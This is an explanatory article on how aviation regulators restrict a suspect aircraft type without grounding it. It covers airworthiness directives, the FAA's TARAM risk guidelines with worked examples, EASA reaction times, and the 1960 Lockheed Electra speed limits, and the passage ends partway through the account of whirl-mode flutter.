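# Operating restrictions on suspect aircraft types: how regulators limit an aircraft without grounding it

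## How a regulator restricts an aircraft type

An operating restriction is a limit that an aviation regulator puts on how, where or how long aircraft of one design may fly after a dangerous fault is found. The aircraft stay in service, but crews may have to fly more slowly, keep below a certain altitude, stay closer to an airport or avoid icing conditions. Regulators restrict a design when they judge the fault too serious to ignore but think the aircraft can still carry people at a tolerable risk while engineers work on a repair. The stricter option is grounding, which bars all aircraft of the design from flying until a stated correction or decision is made.

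Regulators certify aircraft by type, which means all the aircraft built to one approved design, such as the Boeing 787-9. The regulator examines the design, and its approval covers every aircraft that conforms to it. Those aircraft also share any flaws in the design, so when one shows a fault that comes from the design, the regulator has to decide what to do about all the others. The main tool of both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the airworthiness directive (AD), a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition or to fly only under stated limits.

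The American rules are in *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A directive can apply to an aircraft, an engine, a propeller or an "appliance", meaning fitted equipment such as a seat or a radio. Before issuing one, the FAA must find that the product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same design probably have or will develop it. The second finding limits directives to faults of the type. The *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, a draft revision meant to replace the 2010 edition, instructs FAA engineers to deal with a problem in only one aircraft by other means. A manufacturer's assurance that every aircraft already has the fix is no reason to withhold a directive, because the unsafe design remains approved and the modification may not stay on the aircraft.

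Neither finding obliges the FAA to stop the type from flying. Under Part 39, a directive can contain inspections, corrective work, and "conditions and limitations you must comply with", and the FAA can use those limitations to restrict the type. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, defines a directive more plainly in its airworthiness manual. That definition, reproduced in SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive*, includes limitations "under which the aeronautical products may continue to be operated".

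The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (2016) holds that the agency may require any action reasonably related to resolving an unsafe condition. It lists operating limitations alongside inspections, repairs and modifications. It also rejects the argument, made by some in the industry, that the FAA may order only what directly affects the unsafe condition.

### The parts of a directive

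In November 2025 a UPS freighter crashed after its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing came off during take-off. The FAA's second directive on the accident, AD 2025-23-53, published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), is a short example of how such an order is structured. A preamble explains the reasons, and the binding text follows in lettered paragraphs.

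The applicability paragraph specifies which aircraft the rule covers, by model and sometimes by serial number. The FAA's order of 8 November covered the MD-11 and its freighter version. Six days later, the FAA replaced it with an order that also covered the MD-10 and DC-10 models, which have a similar engine and pylon structure. The new order applied to 167 aircraft on the US register. Under Part 39, a rule still applies to an aircraft even if someone has modified or repaired the affected area.

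The regulator then describes the unsafe condition, including what happened and what it could lead to. For the MD-11, the FAA recorded that an engine and pylon had come off, that this could end in "loss of continued safe flight and landing", and that investigators were still looking for the cause. It made both of its findings without knowing the cause.

The time allowed depends on how the fault grows. Drafters count landings for metal fatigue and months for corrosion, which continues while an aircraft stands idle. In an example from the FAA's drafting manual, aircraft show cracks at 10,000 landings, and the engineer may require a first inspection before 5,000. Any aircraft already past 5,000 would then be illegal to fly on the day the rule took effect. To avoid grounding it needlessly, the engineer adds a grace period, weighing the urgency of the fault against the supply of parts and the airlines'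 maintenance schedules. A grace period, which MD-11 operators did not get, is therefore a decision to let a suspect aircraft fly with a deadline as the only restriction.

The required action may be a single repair, a repeated inspection or a limit on operation. The manufacturer often supplies the technical steps in a service bulletin, which the FAA can make legally binding by incorporating it into the directive. There was no bulletin to incorporate for the MD-11, so the FAA required an inspection and any corrective work to be done by a method that one of its managers would have to approve.

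An operator can propose a different way to deal with the fault, called an alternative method of compliance (AMOC), or a different deadline. Part 39 allows anyone to do this if the proposal "provides an acceptable level of safety", but the responsible FAA manager must approve it before the operator can use it. If the manufacturer develops a permanent repair after the directive takes effect, the FAA can lift the restriction on repaired aircraft by approving the repair as an AMOC, without rewriting the directive.

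Some aircraft will be away from a workshop when a directive takes effect. Certain airlines have standing authority to fly them to a repair base, and other operators can ask the FAA for a special flight permit. The FAA may attach conditions to the flight, or refuse it if the aircraft cannot be moved safely. Permits are available under every directive unless the FAA limits or bans them in the text. For the MD-11, the FAA required the same manager's approval for any permit.

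The FAA must also state in the preamble if it considers the directive an interim action, meaning one that limits the risk until a permanent correction exists. The MD-11 directive was interim. Interim restrictions have no expiry date, and the FAA commits to very little by using the label. Its standard wording is that it "might consider further rulemaking" if it later identifies a final action, and the drafting manual requires no follow-up if new data do not support one.

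A restriction ends with a terminating action, the repair or redesign that removes the need for the limit or the repeated inspections. The FAA requires this action when it concludes that removing the source of the problem protects the fleet better over the long term than special procedures, such as flight manual limits on payload and speed. One reason to require it is damage that inspectors cannot reliably detect. If the agency considers the inspections or procedures permanently adequate, it leaves the action optional, and operators may continue with them instead.

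Several operators told the FAA that a directive no longer applies once they have met its requirements. Under the 2016 interpretation, however, the operator must keep the repaired configuration, and any departure from it needs approval as an alternative method.

### Three routes to a binding rule

Under the FAA's May 2025 order *Airworthiness Directives*, engineers in the agency's Aircraft Certification Service develop the substance of a directive, and its lawyers approve the form and legality. Because a directive is a rule that binds the public, the FAA must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules. It can do so in three ways, depending on how long action can safely wait.

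Most directives start as proposals. The FAA publishes a notice in the Federal Register, normally allows at least 30 days for comment, answers the significant comments and then issues the final rule. If the FAA has not issued the rule within 16 months of the close of comments, the proposal becomes outdated and the agency may have to reopen it.

When waiting for public comments would endanger people, the FAA can issue a final rule immediately and invite comments afterwards. To do so, it needs "good cause". For an urgent fault, this means that prior notice would be impracticable because operators must act before a comment period could finish. Under the drafting manual, staff may not artificially shorten a deadline to qualify or cite a heavy workload as the reason.

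The FAA issues an emergency directive when a fault is too urgent to wait for publication. It sends the directive directly to owners and operators, and the directive binds only those who receive it. To bind everyone else, the agency must publish the same text within 30 days, unless it replaces the directive at once. The FAA sent the second emergency directive for the MD-11 and related models on 14 November 2025. The version published on 24 November took effect on 1 December for anyone who had not already received it.

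Urgent directives tend to impose a restriction without requiring the long-term repair, partly for legal reasons. The FAA must justify skipping public comment separately for each action it requires. It can easily do so for a speed limit that must start the next day, but not for a redesign that airlines have two years to install, since that leaves ample time for comment. FAA staff call adding the long-term repair to the urgent rule "bootstrapping", and the law generally forbids it unless the interim measure is too weak to rely on for long and the repair cannot wait for comments either. Otherwise, the FAA imposes the limit immediately and proposes the repair later. It may offer the repair as an option in the meantime.

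### From the directive to the cockpit

A pilot may never read the airworthiness directive that sets a speed limit, so the limit reaches the pilot through the flight manual, the aircraft's FAA-approved handbook. The limitations section is the only part of the manual that pilots must follow, under a separate rule, 14 CFR 91.9. For aircraft already in service, only an airworthiness directive can compel a change to that section. A manufacturer's bulletin urging crews to slow down is not mandatory, even if the FAA approves it.

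The FAA orders the operator to add a stated text to the limitations section of the flight manual. The operator revises the manual, fits a placard if the directive calls for one, and records the change. The new limit then has the same standing as the aircraft's original limits. If the agency only wants to warn crews, it can have the text put in another section, where it is advice. In *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2026), the FAA required operators to revise the flight manual after a report that both main electrical buses of a Falcon 2000EX business jet had failed together on approach, just after the flaps extended.

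Anyone who operates an aircraft that does not meet an applicable directive violates Part 39 "each time you operate the aircraft". An airliner that makes four flights a day without the required page in its manual therefore commits four violations a day. If the law counted only the missed deadline, an operator could pay one penalty and keep flying. The FAA also treats the per-flight count as proof that the duty continues after the initial compliance, because Congress and the agency are concerned with the aircraft's condition whenever it flies. Once the new page is in the manual, a pilot who exceeds the limit violates the separate rule on flight manual limitations.

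### Where grounding fits

Every airworthiness directive under Part 39 sets a condition for further flight, and directives differ in how hard that condition is to meet. An operator may have two years to replace a part or only days to revise the flight manual, or may have to inspect a component every 25 hours. An aircraft type is grounded when nobody can yet meet the condition. Part 39 does not use the word "grounding" and has no separate instrument for it.

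Like an ordinary inspection directive, the MD-11 order barred further flight until the operator had inspected the aircraft and corrected any fault. But it specified no method, and the FAA had no data to estimate the cost of the inspection or corrections. No operator could comply until the manager approved a method, so Bloomberg's *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet's Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe* (2025) accurately reported the first version as a grounding.

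A shortage of parts can also lead to a grounding. When the fix is a replacement part, FAA engineers compare the supply with the risk of waiting. If they cannot keep that risk at an acceptable level until parts arrive, "grounding must occur", according to the drafting manual. Before a grounding directive goes out, the head of the Aircraft Certification Service must approve an alert to the FAA Administrator.

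Regulators can restrict an aircraft type without grounding it through six main kinds of limit, which they can combine. Inspection counts as one because it is a condition for continued flight. For example, after a Boeing 717 landed with its nose gear up, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), AD 2025-21-05, let the 717-200 fleet keep flying on condition that operators repeatedly check a link in the landing gear for cracks.

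| Kind of limit | What the operator or crew must do | How it can lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Stay below a stated airspeed | Puts smaller loads on a weak structure |
| Altitude | Stay below a stated height | Reduces the pressure difference across the cabin wall |
| Range | Stay within a stated flying time of an airport, as with some Boeing 787s | Shortens the flight to safety if an engine fails |
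| Weather | Keep out of stated conditions, such as icing | Keeps the faulty part away from what triggers the fault |
| Equipment | Leave a system off, or fly only with a working backup | Stops the faulty function from acting, or covers for its loss |
| Inspection | Check a part at stated intervals | Finds damage before the part fails |

### State of design and state of registry

An FAA directive binds only operators of aircraft on the US register, so the MD-11 order's count of 167 aircraft excludes those registered in other countries. Every civil aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it, called its state of registry. The state of design is the country whose regulator approved the design, which for Boeing aircraft is the United States.

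Under international rules, the state of design leads on the continuing safety of an aircraft type and issues the mandatory information about it, usually as a directive. ICAO's Circular 95 (2011) made the state of registry responsible for determining the continuing airworthiness of each aircraft. When the state of registry receives a directive from the state of design, it must either adopt it directly or assess it and take appropriate action, according to the training firm Sofema Online's *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*. In the European Union, according to SKYbrary, a directive from a foreign state of design applies to EU-registered aircraft unless EASA has issued a different decision before the directive takes effect.

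That exception lets a registry state impose stricter or looser limits than the state of design, so one country can ground a type that another allows to fly under a speed limit. Before the FAA acts alone on a foreign design, its engineers must contact the foreign regulator early, share the data that suggest an unsafe condition, and ask whether it intends to act. If the FAA then acts alone, it must explain why in the directive and notify other countries' regulators before publishing it.

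## How regulators calculate whether an aircraft may keep flying

When a fault turns up in an airliner type, FAA engineers estimate how many people it is likely to kill, and how soon. The estimate helps the agency decide whether the type needs a directive, whether it can keep flying until parts arrive, and how much a restriction would have to reduce the risk. The FAA calls this procedure the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. It uses separate methods for engine faults, small aeroplanes and helicopters.

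Until November 2011 the FAA had no formal method of this kind for airliners, except for engines and auxiliary power units. Engineers relied on judgement and borrowed loosely from the guidance for certifying new designs, according to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. The formulas below come from the FAA's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which would replace the 2011 edition. Both drafts were out for public comment in March 2025 (Dickstein, 2025, *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*). It is unclear whether the FAA has since finalised either.

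### From a fault to an expected number of deaths

Individual risk is the chance that the fault kills one person on board in one flight hour. Engineers multiply three numbers to get it:

individual risk = failure rate × chance that a failure leads to an accident × share of occupants killed

Fleet risk is the number of deaths to expect across all affected aircraft over a stated period. It brings in the amount of flying and the number of people on each aircraft:

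fleet risk = average individual risk × fleet flight hours in the period × people on board

Engineers usually estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures so far by the hours the fleet has flown. If the part has never failed, they can divide 0.693 by the fleet's hours instead. At that rate, the fleet would have had an even chance of flying those hours without a failure. A design error that is always present in every aircraft has no failure rate, so engineers count another event in the chain that leads to the accident.

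To estimate the chance that a fault will lead to an accident, engineers list everything else that has to go wrong and multiply the probabilities. They prefer evidence from service records and tests. Where those are missing, they use certification data, simulation or expert opinion, and as a last resort their own judgement. If the fault only makes another emergency worse, they count only the extra deaths. For example, a jammed emergency exit does not cause a fire, and some people might have died in the fire even if the exit had opened.

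The share of occupants killed comes from past accidents of the same kind, including those in which nobody died. In one example, the FAA uses 0.68 for an uncontrolled crash. The calculation uses the aircraft's full capacity, including crew, as the number of people on board, because actual passenger numbers are hard to obtain and change over time. For US-built aircraft, the fleet normally means every affected aircraft in the world, not only those on the US register.

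Because an average can hide a group of dangerous flights, the FAA has engineers calculate individual risk for the higher-risk flights if the conditions that raise the risk will occur together on at least ten future flights. Engineers may not use a worst case that combines every condition that could conceivably coincide.

Parts that wear out need different arithmetic, because the failure rate climbs with age. Engineers fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for the lifetimes of parts, and read the failure rate at age *t* from it:

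h(t) = (β / η) × (t / η)^(β − 1)

Here η is the age by which about 63% of parts would have failed, and β describes how steeply the failure rate rises with age. If β is 1, the rate is constant. For fatigue cracks in aluminium the FAA uses 4, so a structure twice as old is eight times as likely to fail on its next flight. The engineer also multiplies by the chance that nobody notices the crack before it causes an accident or an obvious major failure.

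### The guideline values

Engineers first calculate both risks over the remaining life of the fleet, assuming the FAA orders no corrective action, to determine whether the fault is a safety issue. If it is, they repeat the calculation for the period needed to correct the fault, which the FAA calls the control program. That period starts when the FAA's review board decides that corrective action must be mandatory. It includes the time to write the directive and make the parts, and the average time an operator takes to fit them.

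| What engineers calculate | Guideline | Guideline if under 150 people on board | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, no action taken | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Same | Points to a safety issue |
| Fleet risk, no action taken | 3 deaths | 0.02 weighted events | Points to a safety issue |
| Fleet risk during correction | 3 deaths | 0.02 weighted events | Sets the longest acceptable correction period |
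| Fleet risk during the initial response, when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline | 1 death | 0.0067 weighted events | Sets a shorter period |
| Individual risk during correction | 1 in a million per flight hour | Same | Consider urgent action, and keep passenger flying above this level to a minimum |
| Individual risk during correction | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Same | No passenger service for any period |

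In practice, a figure of three expected deaths describes a small chance of a large accident. If a crash of a 200-seat aircraft would kill 160 people, three expected deaths mean about a 2% chance of one such crash before the repair is finished. The one-death guideline corresponds to about 0.6%. The FAA ran this kind of calculation on the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash in 2018, which a later section covers.

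A limit based on expected deaths would be lenient on small aircraft. A type carrying four people would not reach three expected deaths until it had 0.75 expected accidents that killed everyone on board. For types carrying fewer than 150 people, the FAA instead adds up "weighted events", which are expected accidents multiplied by the share of occupants killed. Three deaths among 150 people equals 0.02 weighted events, so the two measures agree at that size.

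Regulators also calculate individual risk because a type with only a handful of aircraft might take years to reach three expected deaths while being very dangerous to anyone who boards it. At a risk of 1 in a million per flight hour, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year on the type has a 1 in 1,250 chance of dying from this one fault within the year. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 1 in 125.

### How the numbers reach a decision

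The FAA does not treat any of these values as binding. According to its handbook, they "are not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action". The Corrective Action Review Board, a panel within the Aircraft Certification Service, makes the decision. Risk should be its main consideration, but it can also weigh other factors and how much confidence the estimate deserves. FAA staff are to recommend something inconsistent with the guidelines only in rare situations. The guideline is a ceiling rather than a target, so even when the calculation allows two years, operators should correct the fault as soon as is reasonably practical.

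The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), an order to the agency's own staff, sets out the wider procedure. An engineer who receives a report of a possible fault makes a quick preliminary assessment. If the fault looks both unsafe and urgent, the FAA starts an emergency directive or an immediate rule and runs the full calculation at the same time. In other cases the calculation comes first, and staff convene the board once the risk reaches two-thirds of the guideline. The most urgent restrictions can therefore take effect before anyone has calculated the risk. The FAA confirms in its draft policy that a directive can precede the analysis.

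### What a restriction does to the calculation

A hypothetical airliner carries 200 people, and its fleet flies 3,000 hours a day, for example 300 aircraft flying ten hours each. A valve fails 5 times in every 100,000 flight hours. Two per cent of these failures end in an accident, and an accident kills 80 per cent of those on board.

Individual risk is 0.00005 × 0.02 × 0.8, or 8 in 10 million per flight hour. That is eight times the guideline for a safety issue but slightly below the level for considering urgent action. Multiplying this risk by 3,000 flight hours a day and 200 people gives 0.48 expected deaths a day. At that rate, the fleet reaches the three-death guideline in just over six days.

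The FAA could not have an ordinary directive ready by then. If it published a proposal with a 30-day comment period, expected deaths would exceed 14 before the period closed. It would have to use an emergency directive or an immediate rule, or ground the type.

Now suppose the failure is dangerous mainly at high altitude, and an altitude limit cuts the chance of an accident fifty-fold, from 2% to 0.04%. Expected deaths fall to 0.0096 a day. The fleet then takes about 310 days to reach the guideline, which gives the manufacturer most of a year to design and deliver a new valve. Individual risk drops to 1.6 in 100 million per flight hour, well under the level that indicated a safety issue.

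When the FAA mandates an interim action such as an operating restriction, engineers recalculate the remaining risk and work out how many days the fleet can fly before it reaches the guideline. Under the handbook, this total covers both the time needed to put the interim action in place and the time left for the final repair. The fleet uses up its allowance much faster before the restriction takes effect. In the invented case, one day of unrestricted flying uses as much of the allowance as fifty days under the height limit. If the new flight manual page takes two days to reach every cockpit, the fleet has used 0.96 of the three expected deaths it is allowed, and the time left shrinks from about 310 days to about 210.

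The result also depends heavily on the fifty-fold reduction in risk, which engineers may have to estimate in a hurry. If the limit cuts the chance of an accident only tenfold, the fleet can keep flying for 62 days. If the type had already suffered a fatal crash, the one-death guideline would apply to the initial response, and even a fifty-fold reduction would allow only about 104 days of flying.

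Different restrictions change different terms in the formula. A speed limit or a ban on flying in icing lowers the failure rate or the chance that a failure becomes an accident. Inspections lower the chance that a crack goes unnoticed. A limit can sometimes remove an outcome from the calculation, because engineers ignore any accident that requires a condition the fleet will not meet during the period. An order that halved the fleet's flying hours would double the time until the fleet reaches the guideline but would not change each passenger's risk per hour.

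### Two examples from the handbook

The FAA works through two cases in the handbook's appendix, both on invented aircraft. One concerns a 78-person airliner with a faulty capacitor design in its passenger entertainment control units. Nine capacitors have short-circuited in 8.64 million flight hours, or about one per million hours. One gave off smoke and sparks and burned through the unit's case, but none is reported to have started a fire. The engineer assumes that one burn-through in twenty would start an uncontrolled fire and that nine such fires in ten would bring down the aircraft. With one burn-through in nine short circuits, the chance of a crash is about 0.5% per short circuit.

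Individual risk is 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, nearly thirty times below the guideline. But the type will fly for another 33 years, with an average of 335 aircraft in service, and the weighted events over that time total 0.03, above the guideline of 0.02. The engineer concludes that the fault appears to need a directive, issued through an ordinary proposal. The aircraft need no restriction in the meantime, because the fleet would accumulate only 0.003 weighted events during the two years the correction takes.

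This draft example contains mistakes. The worksheet describes 0.003 as "very close to the guideline of 0.02" and allows 400 days to correct the fault, but its own inputs give about 4,800 days. It also puts the chance of a fire at one in four, while the text puts it at one in twenty. Using the higher figure would make the calculated risk five times as large.

The other example is a fleet of 53 cargo aircraft whose operators have found three fatigue cracks in wing spars, all because ground staff noticed leaking fuel. The planned correction would take about two years. In that time, the engineer expects 0.70 aircraft to develop serious damage and puts the chance of missing it at 1 in 20. Multiplying the two gives 0.035 weighted events. Individual risk is 1.8 in a million per flight hour.

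This exceeds the individual-risk level for urgent action in passenger service. The aircraft carries freight, so that guideline does not strictly apply, but the FAA concludes that an immediate rule requiring inspections should be considered anyway. In the example, the FAA approves the two-year programme on fleet risk because 0.035 is below a guideline of 0.04, but the guideline table in the same draft gives 0.02, which the programme also exceeds.

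If an inspection order halved the chance of missing a crack, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40, the weighted events would fall to 0.0175 and individual risk to about 0.9 in a million. Both would be just within the guidelines, so the fleet could keep flying for the two years that the permanent repair needs.

### Europe's reaction times

EASA uses a different method. Its guidance material on point 21.A.3B of Part 21, the EU's rules for certifying aircraft designs, relates the danger of a defect to a "reaction time", the average time an aircraft may fly with the defect uncorrected. If the defect would destroy an aircraft once in 10 million flight hours, operators have about 1,500 flight hours, or six months, to correct it. At once in a million hours, they have about 150 hours, or three weeks. At once in 100,000 hours, they have 15 hours, enough to bring the aircraft back to base.

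Regulators allow each aircraft a fixed chance, roughly 1 in 6,700, that a defect will destroy it before the repair. The permitted rate of loss multiplied by the time allowed for the repair is therefore the same in every case.

These reaction times do not depend on the size of the fleet. The invented airliner with the faulty valve would crash once per million flight hours. EASA's table would allow each aircraft about 150 hours, or 15 days at ten hours a day, whereas the FAA's three-death guideline would allow the fleet six days. If the fleet had 30 aircraft instead of 300, the FAA's guideline would allow 62 days and EASA's reaction time would still be 15. The FAA's guideline is therefore stricter than EASA's table for common types and looser for rare ones, which have to rely on the limits on individual risk for protection.

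The two regulators do agree when the risk is very high. At one in 100,000 flight hours, EASA lets an aircraft do little more than fly home, and the FAA does not want passengers exposed to that risk for any period. The two risks differ slightly, since EASA's is the risk of losing an aircraft and the FAA's is the risk to a person.

### The National Academies review

In 2022 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, examined the method as it stood under the 2011 handbook. Its report, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology*, contains thirteen recommendations, most with deadlines of 6 to 18 months.

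The committee's most serious criticism was that neither the handbook nor the order it served gave any guidance on how to measure the uncertainty in a result, or on what the review board should do about it. Some engineers in the Seattle office varied one input at a time to see how the result changed, but only at their own discretion. The committee said this could not replace a proper uncertainty analysis, because it does not show what happens when several uncertain inputs are wrong together. It warned that decision-makers could be misled.

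In the entertainment-unit example, one burned case among nine failures gives an estimate of 11%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 48%. The board sees a single figure of 0.03 weighted events for the lifetime risk, but with every other input unchanged, the risk could be anywhere from 0.0008 to 0.13, a range that includes the guideline of 0.02.

The 2011 handbook also did not always specify where an input should come from, some sources were outdated or unavailable, and no agreement obliged manufacturers and airlines to supply what the analyst needed in time. Two engineers could therefore get different answers for the same fault. FAA offices also used different versions of the method, and the Seattle office had its own manual that was not national policy. The FAA had no formal training curriculum. The committee learned that the agency had only one recognised expert on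 the method and recommended that it designate several within six months.

The committee also found no apparent mechanism for judging how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics perform. Restrictions depend on that performance, because a speed limit lowers the risk only if crews keep to it, and a backup procedure helps only if they carry it out correctly under pressure. The fifty-fold improvement in the invented example assumes that they do. The committee asked the FAA to begin a broad effort with industry to collect data on crew performance, and also asked it to find methods for software reliability.

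The FAA has acted on part of this. It reissued the order in October 2023 with changes it attributes to the committee's recommendations and to the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. One change requires staff to send TARAM information to Congress after certain fatal accidents. A later amendment to the FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* also lists changes to address uncertainty in risk calculations and to update the make-up of the review board.

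The FAA now recommends in the draft handbook that engineers do a sensitivity study when an input rests on judgement, particularly if uncertainty is high, the possible accident is severe or the risk exceeds two-thirds of the guideline. The engineer picks a high and a low value, repeats the calculation with each and records the reasons. Worksheets must include a statement of confidence in words. Engineers are also to check their assumptions against history. If the same inputs would have predicted several accidents in the past but none happened, the estimate is too pessimistic.

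This partly answers the criticism. The FAA advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs and to avoid setting all of them to their high values together, since that would steer the board towards unrealistic worst cases. It also forbids deliberately cautious estimates because they could divert limited resources from faults that need them more. The concern is reasonable, because an agency that exaggerates every fault can no longer rank them. But the committee had asked for a calculation of how likely each result is when all the inputs are uncertain, and the draft does not contain one.

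The draft offers less on the other points. It refers engineers to one FAA section for accident data and help with modelling, and to a data platform that will let them search earlier analyses "once fully implemented". It lists human reliability as an input worth varying in a sensitivity study but gives no method for estimating it. Engineers estimating how well crews will follow a new restriction still have to rely on whatever test data exist, or on judgement.

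## Speed limits: the Lockheed Electra in 1960

The Lockheed L-188 Electra was an American airliner with four turboprop engines, in which a jet turbine drives a propeller. Airlines began flying it in January 1959. Over the next fourteen months two Electras lost a wing in level flight, and all 97 people on board died. The FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, did not know why the wings had come off, but it let the type keep carrying passengers at reduced speed for more than nine months, against the advice of the board investigating the crashes.

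### Two wings lost in flight

On the night of 29 September 1959, Braniff Airways Flight 542 left Houston for Dallas with 34 people on board. Braniff had owned the aircraft for eleven days, and it had flown 132 hours. According to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1961), the flight engineer logged an altitude of 15,000 feet and an airspeed of 275 knots (316 miles an hour) at 23:00 and recorded nothing abnormal. At 23:07 the crew radioed a routine message about a faulty pump. About two minutes later the left wing broke off near Buffalo, Texas. The air along the route was smooth.

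The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated airline accidents as the NTSB does now, knew after almost six months that the wing had broken off in the air but not why. Its investigators were preparing to close the case without determining a cause.

On 17 March 1960, Northwest Airlines Flight 710 lost its right wing at 18,000 feet near Cannelton, Indiana, on the way from Chicago to Miami. All 63 people on board died. The aircraft was eight months old and had flown 1,786 hours. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1961) estimated from how the wreckage fell that the aircraft was flying at about 260 knots when it broke up. Weather data and other pilots' reports made severe turbulence in clear air highly probable. Some passengers who had left the flight at Chicago said the landing there was very hard, while others thought it normal.

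Both aircraft were cruising at a similar speed when a wing failed close to the fuselage. Apart from their design, they had little else in common. One was almost new and in smooth air, while the other had been in daily service for months and probably hit turbulence.

### The two orders

Three days after the Northwest crash, on 20 March, the FAA issued an emergency directive that cut the Electra's maximum cruising speed from 324 knots to 275. Both figures are calibrated airspeeds, which are cockpit readings corrected for instrument error. Calibrated airspeed reflects how hard the air presses on the aircraft, so it is lower than the true speed at altitude, where the air is thinner.

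The new limit was the speed the Braniff engineer had logged nine minutes before his aircraft broke up, and about 15 knots above the Board's later estimate for the Northwest flight. Both aircraft could therefore have been within the limit in their last minutes. Holden writes in *The Electra Enigma* that members of the Northwest investigation team reminded the FAA of the Braniff speed. The Board likewise explained the FAA's next step by saying that both accidents were thought to have happened at or near 275 knots and that the agency wanted an adequate margin.

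On 25 March the FAA lowered the cruising limit to 225 knots and set a never-exceed speed of 245 knots. Time's *Boosting the Safety Margin* reported that the new cruising limit was 105 miles an hour below the normal cruising speed and that 115 Electras were in service.

The FAA attached several other conditions to the 225-knot limit:

- Airlines had to disconnect the autopilots until Lockheed had modified them, because the agency worried that a malfunction might throw the aircraft into a sudden climb or dive.
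- If the gauge showing an engine's torque read zero or full scale, the crew had to turn that propeller's blades edge-on to the air immediately.
- Ground staff had to follow Lockheed's refuelling procedure, since overfilling a tank had once deformed a wing.
- Within 30 days, airlines had to inspect the inside of every wing, especially the ribs, as well as parts of the tail. They also had to inspect the structure after any hard landing, overweight landing or severe turbulence.

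FAA inspectors also watched Electra crews more closely for 30 days, including how well they kept to the speed limits.

A regulator can impose conditions like these before it knows the cause. The autopilot, refuelling and propeller rules each dealt with one suspected fault and would achieve nothing if that suspicion was wrong, but the speed limit was useful against many faults. Gust loads rise roughly in line with airspeed, and the pressure of the oncoming air rises with the square of airspeed, so that pressure is a third lower at 225 knots than at 275. Flying slowly would therefore help a weak wing whether the trouble came from turbulence, the controls or some unknown vibration. It would not help against a cause unrelated to airspeed, such as a fuel explosion.

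Electras had flown under a speed restriction before. Soon after the first deliveries, Lockheed dived a test aircraft through turbulence and damaged the wing between its two right-hand engines. Airlines flew the delivered aircraft at restricted speeds until Lockheed had reinforced that part of the wing. The engineers could examine the damaged wing and knew what to strengthen. In March 1960 they had only wreckage, so a limit could be based on the speeds at which the wing had failed in two crashes, without establishing which speeds were safe.

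### The argument over grounding

The Board thought a speed limit was not enough and urged the FAA to ground the type until someone found the cause. Its staff in Indiana refused to fly home on Electras. On 22 March the head of the FAA, Elwood Quesada, met privately with about 60 people, including airline presidents and representatives of Lockheed, the Board and NASA. Nobody took minutes, and the main account of the meeting is Robert Serling's 1963 book *The Electra Story*.

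The Board's chairman, James Durfee, repeated the call for a grounding. Donald Nyrop, the president of Northwest, then said he would ground his own Electras whatever the FAA decided. He had already asked Lockheed to return the older Boeing Stratocruisers that Northwest had traded in. The other airlines objected that if Northwest stopped flying the Electra, public opinion would force them to stop too, and they talked him out of it.

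That argument was commercial rather than technical, but the airlines had good reason to worry. American Airlines lost nearly 2,300 Electra reservations in the ten days after the Northwest crash. Holden reports that passenger numbers fell by as much as 35%, and that the small airline PSA had only four aircraft, all Electras. *New Restrictions On Electra Airliners* (1960), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described the 225-knot order as a move to reassure the public while investigators looked for the cause.

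By mid-April airlines had inspected 41 Electras and found that 39 had damaged rivets in the clips that join the wing's skin to its ribs. The worst had seven damaged rivets. Lockheed replied that each aircraft had 2,754 of these clips and that about 0.05% had failed, one or two per aircraft, which was normal for any airframe at overhaul. The FAA agreed and concluded that the damage could not have caused the crashes. The Board was more concerned because no Electra had been in airline service for much more than a year, and it thought such early failures might point to a larger weakness in the wing.

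On 12 April the Board again recommended a grounding, this time only until airlines had inspected every Electra in the United States. Quesada met its five members two days later and refused. Everyone at the meeting agreed to keep the recommendation quiet to avoid alarming the public. Within days Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana, the state where the Northwest flight had crashed, revealed it at a press conference and demanded a grounding. In the Senate, Stuart Symington of Missouri answered that the decision belonged to the FAA, and that its actions were already expected to cost Lockheed more than $25 million.

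On 25 April the FAA announced that airlines had inspected every Electra in US domestic service and that all were safe. The Press' *Electras in America* (1960) reported that the Board publicly confirmed its recommendation at the same time. Quesada kept the speed limit until Lockheed finished re-examining the design.

By April the two sides were closer than they appeared in public. In March the Board had wanted to ground the Electra until the cause was found, which could have taken months. In April it wanted to ground the aircraft only until the inspections ended, less than two weeks later.

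### Whirl-mode flutter

Quesada had asked Lockheed for this re-examination on 25 March, and the company put about 250 engineers on it. They flew a heavily instrumented Electra through violent turbulence over the Sierra Nevada, measured the stiffness of an aircraft built at nearly the same time as the Northwest aircraft, and ran calculations with up to 59 simultaneous equations. They also tested scale models in wind tunnels, including one at NASA's Langley centre. On 12 May, eight weeks after the second crash, Lockheed announced the cause.

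Flutter is a vibration of the wing that takes energy from the passing air and grows until the structure breaks. Tests before and after the crashes showed that an undamaged Electra wing resisted flutter well beyond normal speeds, so something else had to be shaking it. The engineers found that a wobbling propeller on one of the outer engines could do this, in five steps:

1. Damage loosens the structure that holds the engine to the wing.
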